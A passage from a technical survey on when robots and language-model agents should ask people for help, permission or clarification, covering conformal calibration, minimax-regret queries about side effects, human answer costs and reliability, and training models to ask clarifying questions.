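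Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on whether the whole task succeeds. Their robot uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A second network estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

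To choose the threshold, they run the robot on calibration tasks with many candidate thresholds and count the failures, F. If the true failure rate were exactly at the limit ε, the chance of seeing F or fewer failures in N runs would be

p = P(B ≤ F), where B ~ Binomial(N, ε).

With 100 runs and a limit of 20%, for instance, the chance of seeing ten or fewer failures would be less than 1%. A threshold passes if p is small enough, and p must be smaller when there are more candidates. The robot then uses the passing threshold that produced the fewest requests for help.

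In simulation, the robot reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and missed it in the other, with 78.9% against a target of 80%. With one of the three models, it succeeded in 72.0% of tasks on average and asked for help at 49% of its decision points. Asking equally often but at random times gave 65.5%, and never asking gave 62.8%, so the timing of the questions mattered. On the longest tasks, the same model asked at 66% of decision points but succeeded only 42.7% of the time, against a target of 40%. When the robot asked for help, a separately trained expert policy supplied the next movement. The tests therefore covered requests for help with control, and they don't show how well the method would detect uncertainty about what a person wants.

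### New surroundings

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new tasks differ from the calibration tasks. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) measured this with simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. Like KnowNo, their method calibrates on the hardest step of each route. It also adjusts each score for the agent's confidence at that step, which lets more options into the set when confidence is low.

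When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the average share of routes whose sets included the correct action at every step stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In buildings the agents hadn't seen in training or calibration, this share fell short of the target in five of six combinations of agent and dataset. The average share of individual steps whose sets included the correct action still met the target, but the sets were large, averaging 6.7 actions for one agent at a 90% target.

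Feliren and colleagues also tested having the agent ask only when the set exceeds a chosen size. Without help, the agent completed 71.2% of routes.

| When the agent asks | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Asking only when the set held more than eight actions gave most of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. But the argument that links coverage to success no longer applies when an agent picks one of several plausible actions without asking. The helper in this test was the simulator, which knew the whole map and never made a mistake.

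One remedy is to recalibrate whenever conditions change. Liu and colleagues do this each time their robot adds expert corrections to its memory, because the new examples change both its movements and its uncertainty. Their guarantee holds after each update only if they draw fresh calibration tasks. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) instead updates the calibration during use and allows for an expert who gives feedback only some of the time. *When Environments Shift* (2026) generates synthetic data that resembles the new surroundings and adds a margin for the remaining difference. This method kept simulated robots safe in unseen environments, but it was used to plan safe movement, not to decide when to ask.

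### Fewer questions and better answers

Requiring a low error rate tends to produce large sets and frequent questions. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) also limits how often the robot may ask for help, and looks for settings that meet both limits. With a weak model, such settings may not exist. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model explain the possible options before scoring them, to get smaller sets.

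Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tune the planner itself in *CoFineLLM*. Their training adds a penalty when the right action and at least one other both pass the threshold. It adds none when the right action doesn't pass, so the model first learns to include the right action and then to exclude the others. They recompute the threshold regularly during training because the model's confidences keep changing. The resulting planner asked for help less often than planners trained in other ways, and they report that it also handled real-robot tasks that differed from those used for training and calibration.

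None of this protects the robot from a wrong answer. If it asks in 67% of tasks, as in KnowNo's kitchen test, and people answer 10% of the questions wrongly, the guaranteed rate of right plans falls from 85% to about 78%. A calibrated list may reduce such errors. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people did tasks more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory doesn't yet settle how a person should use such a set. The trial's result also may not apply to a robot's questions, because it tested whether a model's list helps people find a correct answer. Someone choosing between two mugs usually knows the answer already, and is more likely to get it wrong because they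 are distracted or mishear the question.

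## Asking about rewards and side effects before committing to a plan

A robot can understand an instruction and still not know which plan the person would approve of. If someone tells it to turn off the only switch in the next room, and the quickest route crosses a clean carpet, the goal is clear, but the person hasn't said whether the robot may get the carpet dirty. The robot then needs to ask about the plan's reward or side effects, ideally before it sets off.

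*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses minimax regret to choose both plans and questions, which doesn't require a probability for each thing the person might want. Later work on side effects uses the same rule.

### Minimax regret

Suppose a robot has to clean a floor while someone is at home. It can vacuum or sweep, and it doesn't know whether the person minds noise.

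| Plan | Reward if the person doesn't mind noise | Reward if they do | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Sweep | 4 | 3 | 6 |

A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan under the same reward function. If the person minds noise, vacuuming earns 3 less than sweeping. If they don't, sweeping earns 6 less than vacuuming. Vacuuming has the smaller worst case, so the robot vacuums. In general, if V_r(π) is the total reward of plan π under reward function r, the robot picks the plan that minimises

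max_r [max_π′ V_r(π′) − V_r(π)],

where r ranges over every reward function that is still possible.

A robot that averages over a belief would instead sweep if it were more than two-thirds sure that the person minds noise. Averaging works better when the probabilities are accurate, because minimax regret gives a one-in-a-thousand possibility as much weight as a likely one. But minimax regret guarantees, without relying on any probabilities, that sweeping would have earned at most 3 more, whatever the person wants.

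Maximin, another cautious rule, picks the plan with the best worst-case reward. It would choose sweeping, which earns at least 3, and so give up a possible 6 points to protect 3. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret partly because maximin leads to such conservative plans.

### Finding out what the rewards are

People find it very hard to give an exact reward for every action in every state of an MDP. Regan and Boutilier therefore start with an upper and a lower bound for each reward. The agent asks yes/no questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds, so each answer halves the range. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini avoid numbers altogether by having a tutor compare sequences of rewards.

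The simplest strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest range. Regan and Boutilier also tried weighting each range by how often the agent would collect that reward, either under its current plan or under the rival plan that could beat it by the most. With this weighting, the agent has no reason to ask what the garage is worth if neither plan ever enters it.

They tested both strategies on 20 small random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. With the weighted strategy, the agent had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and it could prove that its policy was optimal after fewer than 100. By the end, the reward ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range cut this to 15.6%, so the agent learned much more about the rewards, but its regret fell more slowly.

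In a larger test, the agent had to divide computing resources between two servers. Its regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

Even 50 questions would be far too many for someone who wants a switch turned off. The simulated users always answered correctly, but a real person's wrong answer could rule out the true reward function, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) adds that minimax regret bounds the loss only after the questions are answered and doesn't limit the number of questions in advance. A bound for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another, so a robot that moves to a new home may have to ask more questions.

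Computation is a further obstacle. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) speeds it up by first finding every policy that is best under at least one possible reward function. When the reward function depended on two unknown numbers, there were about two such policies on average, and the search took a second. With eight unknown numbers, there were about 6,100 policies, and the search took 22 hours. A large building is less of a problem for this method than a person who might care about many different things, since increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from 3.5 to 11.3 policies.

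### Which side effects to ask about

Questions about side effects can be simpler, because the robot only needs to know whether it may change something. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe the world as a list of features, such as the state of each carpet, the position of each box and whether each door is open. The robot knows it may change some features, called free, and must not change others, called locked. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats each of them as locked until the person approves the change.

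To rule out irrelevant questions, the robot works out which features it would ever want to change. It first plans as if it were free to change every unknown feature. In one example, the best plan then crosses a carpet to reach a switch. The robot locks the carpet, treating it as something it may not change, and plans again. The new plan moves a box and opens a door. The robot keeps locking different combinations of the features that have come up and replanning, until no plan changes a feature it hasn't already seen.

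This produces four plans, which together involve the carpet, two boxes and one door. Another box and another door don't appear in any of them, so asking about those two couldn't help. The robot can also skip 11 of the 16 combinations. For example, if the best plan with the carpet locked doesn't touch the second box, it will still be the best plan with that box locked too.

The robot may still have more relevant features than the person wants to be asked about. Zhang and colleagues therefore let it interrupt once to ask about a fixed number of features. It chooses them by minimax regret, applied to questions instead of plans, so it asks the question with the smallest worst-case loss compared with asking any other question.

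Suppose the robot has an approved route to the switch that takes 10 steps. Crossing a carpet would cut this to 4, and moving a box would cut it to 7. The robot may ask about only one of them.

| What the person would allow | Steps after asking about the carpet | Steps after asking about the box | Regret of the carpet question | Regret of the box question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet only | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
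| Box only | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about the carpet leaves a worst-case regret of 3 steps, and asking about the box leaves 6, so the robot asks about the carpet. Comparing average savings instead could reverse this choice. If the person has a 10% chance of allowing the carpet and a 90% chance of allowing the box, asking about the carpet saves 0.6 steps on average and asking about the box saves 2.7. A robot that knows how people feel about dirty carpets should probably use that knowledge. The rule also assumes the robot will ask one question, so it doesn't account for whether saving six steps is worth the interruption.

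A poorly chosen question can't make this robot less safe. If the person refuses, or the robot asks about the wrong thing, it takes the 10-step route. Zhang and colleagues point out that designers can therefore use rough approximations to choose questions in large problems, as long as the robot still changes only what it knows it is allowed to change.

In 1,500 simulated trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A greedy method, which adds features to the question step by step, often did as well when the question covered only a few features. When the question could cover nearly all of them, even random choices did well. The method's benefit was largest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten carpets were relevant.

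The two methods also differed when the robot could close a door behind it. The greedy method used both its questions on the door, asking whether the robot could open it and whether the robot could leave it open. The minimax method asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

### When no plan has approval yet

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that, unlike the one with the 10-step route, has no approved route to fall back on. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the person. To ask as few questions as possible on average, this robot needs a probability that the person will approve each change.

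Suppose both routes to the switch go through a closed door. One then crosses a carpet, and the other requires moving a box. The person has a 50% chance of approving the door and a 60% chance of approving each of the others. It is better to ask about the door first, even though a yes is less likely, because a refusal rules out both routes. Starting with the door takes 1.7 questions on average, while pursuing the plan most likely to be safe takes 2.24.

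Zhang and colleagues find such questions by keeping two lists. One contains the features that each route would change. The other contains the blocking sets, which are the smallest groups of features whose refusal would leave no route. Here the blocking sets are the door alone, and the carpet and box together. The robot has a safe plan once the person has approved at least one feature in every blocking set. It knows that no safe plan exists once they have refused at least one feature on every route. The score for asking about a feature is

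(chance of approval × share of blocking sets containing it) + (chance of refusal × share of routes containing it).

The door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The carpet and the box each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door. After each answer, it updates both lists.

This score can lead the robot to ask more questions than necessary when a safe plan is unlikely. If the door has a 90% chance of approval and the others only 10% each, the robot still asks about the door first and averages 2.71 questions. With a more complex score that also considers how likely a safe plan is to exist, it starts with the carpet or the box and averages 2.09. In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both scores came close to the fewest questions possible, and the more complex one came closer. Finding the exact best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, while using either score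 took far less time.

Both studies assume that a person's answer about one feature gives no information about the others. But someone who forbids the robot to cross one carpet would probably forbid it to cross another, so a robot that ignores this connection will ask needless questions.

### Asking what to do

Instead of asking for permission, a robot can ask what the person would do in its place. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, call this an action query. The robot can ask about its present situation or about one it might meet later. It knows how its actions affect the world but has only a belief over possible reward functions. To learn from the answer, it assumes that the person usually picks a good action:

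P(a | r, s) ∝ exp(α Q_r(s, a)).

Q_r(s, a) is the long-term reward, under reward function r, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The robot uses the answer to update its belief by Bayes' rule, and it gives the answer more weight when α is larger.

Cohn and colleagues choose the query with the highest expected value of information. They compared their method with an older one that asks about the state in which the robot is least sure what the person would do. In a simulated grid where only rewards in the near future mattered much, the older method did about as well as random questions, because it chose questions without regard to whether the robot would soon need the answer. When later rewards counted for more, the older method sometimes did better than theirs by the fourth or fifth question. This can happen because their method plans only one question ahead.

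In a driving simulation, the value-based method took about 200 times as long as the older method to assess each possible question. When computation time was limited, the best approach was to shortlist questions with the older method and then choose from them with the value-based one. All these tests used simulated operators, so they don't show how well people would answer questions about traffic they aren't in.

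People may also take a while to reply. *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, by Cohn, Durfee and Singh, has the agent plan its question together with what it will do while it waits.

### Asking designers to choose a reward function

Questions can also help the person who writes the reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who is building an agent to buy her flights. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the penalties for price and stops until the agent picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. None of her tests reveals that she forgot about overnight flights, and the agent later buys one.

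Inverse reward design, an earlier method, treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what they want. Here, that evidence shows only that Alice likes the $7 flight best. The active version asks her to choose between two candidate reward functions, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the second reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

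Mindermann and colleagues propose an agent that asks its designer to choose from small sets of reward functions, selecting each question by expected information gain. In simulations, agents that asked such questions soon did better in new environments than one whose designer chose once from the full set. Five questions were sometimes enough even when they were random, and questions selected by information gain did substantially better than random ones. The designer can also adjust the weight of a single feature while the others stay fixed, which may be easier than comparing two very different reward functions. The study had no human designers, so it didn't test whether people find either task easy.

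### Features that the robot doesn't represent

The main weakness of all these methods is that the robot can ask only about features in its model. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks about the carpet because someone included the carpet's cleanliness in the model. Otherwise, the robot would have crossed the carpet without asking. The rule that unknown features stay locked doesn't help, since it applies only to features in the model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't include that effect. The paper proposes learning from the user's feedback or changing the environment.

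Asking about whole actions or outcomes only partly avoids the problem. A person who says which way they would steer may be thinking of a rug that the robot doesn't represent. The robot would have to explain the answer using only the features it has, and might conclude that the person wants it to keep away from a nearby table. In active inverse reward design, the agent also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment.

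Language models are a partial answer, because they contain a good deal of information about what people tend to care about. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a person's demonstration with what the robot would have done. A language model suggests a missing feature that could explain the difference, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop, and writes code to measure it. The robot then learns a new reward function and repeats the process if its behaviour still doesn't match the demonstration.

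In three simple mazes with new goals, this brought the robot within 1% of the best possible score. But the simulation used the true features to determine when the match was good enough, and a real robot would need a person to judge that. The person also has to demonstrate the task in a way that reveals the missing feature.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken corrections instead. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the robot's features, broadens it to all electronics, and removes features that don't matter. Broadening was important. Peng and colleagues' method, which can only add features, scored 1.00 (the best possible behaviour) when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing one was too narrow. However, people can only correct the robot after it has done something wrong,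 and only if they notice.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot itself asks for the demonstrations it needs. If a person keeps a cup level in every demonstration but varies its distance from a laptop, the robot infers that it understands the first feature but not the second. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, these requests recovered the person's reward function significantly better than random requests did. The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), uses the same kind of signal to choose which preferences to ask about. It still assumes that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, though a language model may supply the list.

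A language model could in principle also list everything that a plan might disturb, and Zhang and colleagues' method could then discard the irrelevant items and choose a question from the rest. A longer list would need more computation, but the larger risk is that the method would discard a relevant item. To judge whether a rug is relevant, the robot has to predict which routes would dirty it. If the language model's code for "dirty rug" doesn't account for muddy wheels, the robot will conclude that its route leaves the rug clean, and it won't ask about the rug.

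## What questions cost people and how reliable the answers are

To decide whether to ask a question, an agent needs to know how much the question burdens the person and how often the answer is right. Its designer often has to guess both. To estimate the burden, Whitney and colleagues started with the number of seconds each question took. Many simulated tests assume that every answer is correct. Studies with real people suggest that both burden and accuracy vary a good deal with the question, the moment and the person.

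### Time, effort and control

The time people spend answering questions is the easiest burden to measure. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soda by moving its arm. After two demonstrations of each skill, the robot asked two scripted questions. For the cereal, it made a pouring movement and asked whether that was right. For the salt, it moved its hand to a new position and asked for a demonstration from there. For the soda, it asked about one feature of the movement, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

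| What the robot asked for | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who found it easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on its own attempt | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 10 of 18 |
| Another demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 3 of 18 |
| Whether a feature matters | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 5 of 18 |

Watching an attempt and giving a verdict on it took 17.4 seconds, slightly more than the 16.7 seconds for a question about a feature, though the verdict alone was the quickest answer to give. A few people misunderstood the soda questions and needed to hear them again. Without those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds. The differences in ease weren't statistically significant.

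Measuring time in seconds also leaves out how it feels to be questioned. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which 24 people used paper shapes to teach the robot Simon simple concepts, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle on top of a square. One version of the robot never asked anything. The others asked after every example, only when the teacher's examples had stopped being useful, or only when the teacher invited a question.

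On average, people enjoyed all three versions of the robot that asked questions more than the silent one. But they felt less in control when the robot asked after every example, and some disliked getting so many questions. Between the other two versions, two-thirds preferred the robot that asked only when invited. The rest preferred to let the robot decide when to ask, partly because it took less effort. A fixed penalty per question can't represent this difference, because the difference depends on who decides when the robot asks.

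Lost work is another possible measure, but it may miss most of the burden that questions place on people. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* describes a mobile robot that predicts when it can interrupt someone. In its large user study, people kept up their performance on their own task despite the interruptions, so a designer who measured only lost work would have concluded that questions were almost no burden.

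### Who is asked, and when

Some of the most detailed evidence on timing comes from robots that need physical help. Giving that help usually takes more effort than answering a question, so the numbers don't carry over directly to questions, but many of the same factors probably matter. The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University carry messages and objects around an office building. They have no arms, so they need someone to press the elevator buttons. If nobody is at the elevator, they can go to an office and ask for help there.

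Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about when they would help a robot. Whether they were in a meeting, how often the robot had asked that week and how recently it had last asked all significantly affected their willingness. People also cared whether the robot needed their help in particular. After walking to the elevator to help, 69% would be willing to help again within eight hours if they had found nobody else there, but only 47% would if they had found someone who could have helped instead. The robot, CoBot, therefore waits at the elevator for a while before it disturbs anyone in an office.

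To choose an office, the robot estimates the probabilities that the person is in (α), is willing to help (w) and knows how (e). The chance that a visit succeeds is α × w × e. If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the chance is only 36%. Willingness depends on how busy the person is and on past requests. The planner also adds costs for the robot's trip, the interruption, the helper's walk and the chance that the help is unnecessary.

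The survey asked people to predict their own behaviour, which may differ from what they would do if a robot came to their door. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) reports what people did, though only in an online game. Each of the 140 players took the role of an IT administrator hurrying between rooms to fix computers. A mail robot sometimes stopped them and asked to be led to a room. The researchers varied the players' deadlines and how often the robot asked.

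They then fitted a model in which the probability of helping is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), with

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ.

Here b is how busy the person is, from 0 (no deadline) to 1 (no time to spare), ρ is the share of recent encounters in which the robot asked for help, and h is the person's own helpfulness, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. These values give the following chances of getting help.

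| Time available | How often the robot asks | Average person | Person one standard deviation more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Any rate | 49% | 92% |
| Just enough to help as well | One encounter in five | 24% | 78% |
| Just enough to help as well | Every encounter | 11% | 58% |
| Barely enough for their own task | One encounter in five | 7% | 46% |
| Barely enough for their own task | Every encounter | 1% | 8% |

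Frequent requests had no significant effect on people with free time, but they discouraged busy people from helping. Individual differences mattered as much as deadlines, so a robot that assumed requests were equally burdensome for everyone would pester some people and miss willing helpers.

In a second experiment, 100 people each met two robots. One accounted for both individual differences and workload, and the other ignored one of these. Over 20 encounters, the first robot asked for help 7.8 times on average, compared with 9.6 times for the robot that ignored individual differences and 10.4 for the one that ignored workload. It still got slightly more help than either, and people turned it down 3.9 times, compared with 6.4 and 6.9 for the other two.

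Nanavati and colleagues still had to assume a penalty for each request, which they set at 0.2, where reaching the right room was worth 1. In their trials with simulated users, the robots always asked when the penalty was 0 and never asked when it was 1, so comparing the models required an intermediate value. The figure is sensible for an experiment but doesn't measure how much an interruption burdened the players. The researchers also warn that a robot that seeks out helpful people could put an unfair share of the burden on women, whom others often expect to be more helpful.

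### Silence and half-true answers

In the first of these experiments, the robot made 1,260 requests. Players led it to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "can't help" 21.3% of the time and ignored it 45.3% of the time. In the remaining 4.1%, they helped inaccurately or by mistake, so they ignored the robot about eleven times as often as they gave it bad help. People would probably ignore fewer questions about a task they had requested themselves, but a robot that models only wrong answers leaves out what may be the most common failure, getting no answer.

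Silence is also hard to interpret. Some players thought helping the robot was someone else's job, others thought it should already know the building, and one sometimes didn't feel like helping. Because the model mispredicted 22% of responses, the researchers made the robot update its belief about each person more slowly than under Bayes' rule, so that one refusal doesn't convince it that the person is unhelpful.

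An answer can also be sincere and still mislead. Most people answered Simon's questions about pouring with a plain yes or no. One later wrote in the survey that their yes "would only work for a full box of cereal". A robot that recorded this yes as correct would learn a rule that failed once the box was half empty. The usual error rate classifies each answer as right or wrong, so it can't represent one that is right only under some conditions. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should be able to interpret replies such as "sometimes".

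### Checking a correction before accepting it

People can be wrong when they volunteer information, too. Someone might tell a robot that the saltshaker is in the cabinet, forgetting that they moved it elsewhere yesterday. Most systems that learn from spoken corrections assume the corrections are true. In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose GAVA, a method that lets an agent accept a correction, reject it, inspect the environment or ask the speaker.

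The agent first compares the claim with what it has already seen. If it has seen the saltshaker in the cabinet, it accepts the claim. If it has looked inside and the complete list of contents doesn't include a saltshaker, it rejects the claim. Otherwise it chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. Let π be the probability that the claim is true and L the loss from a wrong decision. Accepting the claim has an expected loss of (1 − π)L, and rejecting it πL. The expected loss from asking is

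c + (1 − γ) × min(π, 1 − π) × L + γ(1 − η)L,

where c is the price of the question, γ is the chance of a usable reply, and η is the chance that a usable reply is right. The second term covers the cases where the agent gets no usable reply and has to guess, and the third covers wrong replies.

In the main experiments, each action in the simulated house carried a penalty of 1, a question usually carried a penalty of 1.75, and a wrong decision carried a penalty of 6. The penalty for asking depends on the speaker. If a claim has a 50% chance of being true, guessing has an expected penalty of 3, while walking to a closed cabinet and opening it has a penalty of 2.

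| Usable replies | Usable replies that are right | Expected loss from asking | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.75 | Ask |
| 95% | 98% | 2.01 | Open the cabinet |
| 70% | 90% | 3.07 | Open the cabinet |
| 45% | 80% | 3.94 | Open the cabinet |

With the third speaker, asking is slightly worse than guessing. Nine out of ten usable replies are right, but the question is burdensome, and three times in ten it gets no usable reply.

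Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. From 162 starting points, they generated 972 corrections, half of them true and half false. GAVA judged every one correctly in the first test, but so did an agent that always inspected, because the simulation returned a complete and accurate list of each place's contents.

The next test used unreliable speakers in 340 scenarios. A version of GAVA that assumed perfect replies made the wrong decision in 7.6% of them. The standard version, which factored in how reliable the speakers were, made no wrong decisions, mainly because it rarely relied on them. It inspected first in 306 scenarios and asked first in only 10. Its total cost was also lower, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

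A third version used common sense about where things belong, estimating π from how often each object had been in each place in the training data. It could therefore accept a likely claim without checking. Compared with treating every claim as equally likely to be true or false, this lowered the average cost, including the penalty for mistakes, by 0.42 in the first set of scenarios and 0.52 in a second set. It made four mistakes in 340 decisions in the first set and four in 308 in the second.

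The benefit of being able to inspect is less clear. In the second set, the researchers gave another agent the same estimates and let it ask but not inspect. GAVA's average cost was 0.21 lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 lower to 0.22 higher, so the result doesn't establish that inspecting is better than asking a speaker of known reliability.

The researchers chose the reliability rates and gave them to the agent, which is a generous assumption because an agent in a real home would have to learn them. They acknowledge that the false claims may not resemble the mistakes people make, and that checking a claim is easy in the simulation. Each correction was a single claim about a location, already converted into a standard form, so an insistent tone could not sway the agent. Every method also completed every task, so the mistakes were always recoverable.

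### What simulated users leave out

Most recent evaluations of clarifying questions use simulated users, including the tests with groceries, recipes and breakfasts described earlier. Typically, a language model receives a written account of what the user wants and answers the agent's questions from it. This is cheap and repeatable, so researchers can compare agents on hundreds of tasks. It also gives each task a known right answer, which real people don't always provide.

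*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* avoids one problem with such tests. The agent predicts answers with its own model of the user, which differs from the simulator that answers in the test, so it doesn't know exactly how the simulator behaves. But the framework still assumes that the user answers every question. In the breakfast test, the agent that always asked got an answer every time, though a real person would probably have given up on it before answering every question.

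Annoyance and inattention both tend to grow with the number of questions. Simulations are therefore most likely to mislead when one agent asks far more questions than another. Comparing two agents that each ask about two questions is safer. Several researchers have added random errors or refusals to their simulations, but usually at a fixed rate, even though a tired person makes more mistakes after the tenth question than after the first.

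A simulated user also has its preferences from the start, while a person may work them out only when the robot asks. One of Simon's teachers said that the soda question "actually made me think", and another couldn't answer yes or no because it depended. If people form preferences while answering, the wording and order of the questions could affect those preferences, and a simulator that reads from a fixed profile can't reproduce that effect.

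Direct comparisons of simulated users with real people are rare and small. In the check of REVOIR's simulated user described earlier, people disagreed with most of its rejections. The office game allows a rougher comparison. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, Nanavati and colleagues expected their robots to ask in 25% to 50% of encounters. With real players, the three robots averaged 39%, 48% and 52%. This is fairly close, but it only covers how often the robots asked. A simulator's predictions could be right about that and still be wrong about how people felt about being asked.

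### Worn attention or justified trust

Frequent questions might tire people until they approve whatever the robot suggests. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that someone wants the blue mug, holds it up and asks, "This one?" If it assumes that 90% of replies are right, a yes raises its confidence to 95%. But if the person says yes to everything, the reply carries no information and the true chance is still 70%. A designer who measures the burden of questions by response time might even conclude that it is falling, because people answer faster once they stop thinking.

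Parts of this are reasonably well supported. Two of the remote drivers in Fong and colleagues' study ignored or silenced their robot. Busy players in the office game helped less when the robot asked more. When Simon asked after every example, people answered a larger share of its questions than in the other versions but also turned down more of the useful ones. One participant said that teaching was easy "because I didn't have to think". But none of these studies tested whether people approved suggestions without considering them, and the sessions were probably too short for such a habit to form. The office game took about 35 minutes, while a household robot might ask questions for years.

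The best evidence that questions build justified trust also comes from the experiment with Simon. After each session, Cakmak and colleagues asked the teachers how accurately they thought the robot had learned the concept. Teachers overestimated the silent robot's accuracy, and only 6 of 24 taught it the concept exactly. Their estimates for the versions that asked questions were closer to the truth and tended to be too low. A person who knows what the robot hasn't understood is less likely to stop teaching too early or to rely on it for something it can't do.

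Everyone taught the silent robot first, though, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. People who underestimated the robot kept teaching it after it had learned the concept, and the questions didn't save a significant amount of time. The teachers also rated the questioning robot as more intelligent, even though it sometimes asked about examples it could already classify. Some of them noticed this by testing the robot on its own question, and one then doubted whether it was asking for the right examples.

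## Training models to ask

Most of the methods described so far leave the language model unchanged and add a procedure that decides when to ask. Researchers can also train the model itself to ask, but they then have to overcome tendencies from its earlier training.

### Why models seldom ask

Language models usually learn first from examples of good replies and then from people's judgements of which reply is better, and both stages can make them less likely to ask questions.

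Someone who demonstrates a task usually knows the goal. A person who wants oat milk and records themselves making breakfast takes the oat milk, so a model that copies the recording learns to reach for a carton without asking which one. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in the simulated breakfast kitchen described earlier, by training a model to copy the actions of another model that had read the user's preferences. The trained model asked about one question per task and satisfied about 17% of the preferences, while an untrained model that never asked satisfied about 28%.

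In the second stage, raters see a conversation and rank possible next replies. If someone asks for "the mug", the reply "Here is the red mug" looks finished, while "Which mug would you like?" hasn't yet given the person anything, and the rater never sees what the person's answer would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this makes raters favour complete but presumptuous answers.

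Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, gave GPT-3.5 real conversations up to the point where an expert spoke, then compared its next message with the expert's. Language teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6%. In emotional support conversations, the experts asked in 3.1% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did. The researchers conclude that training on examples didn't close the gap and that training on preferences widened it. The evidence that preference training reduces clarifying questions in particular is weaker. In the emotional support conversations, an open Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20% of its messages before preference training and 16% after, but it asked for clarification less than 1% of the time both before and after, too rarely to compare.

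### Judging a question by the conversation it leads to

The remedy that Zhang, Knox and Choi propose is to let the conversation continue before anyone judges it. Each rater answers the model's question, sees the final reply, and prefers whichever first reply led to what they wanted. The raters may have understood the original request differently, so each possible first reply gets the score

score = (raters who end up with the right result) / (all raters).

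Suppose half the raters want the blue mug and half want the red one. Bringing the blue mug scores 0.5, and asking "Which mug?" scores 1 if the model uses the answers correctly. If all the raters want the blue mug, both options score 1, and the tie-breaking rule favors acting without a question. A vague question scores poorly because its answer doesn't help the model.

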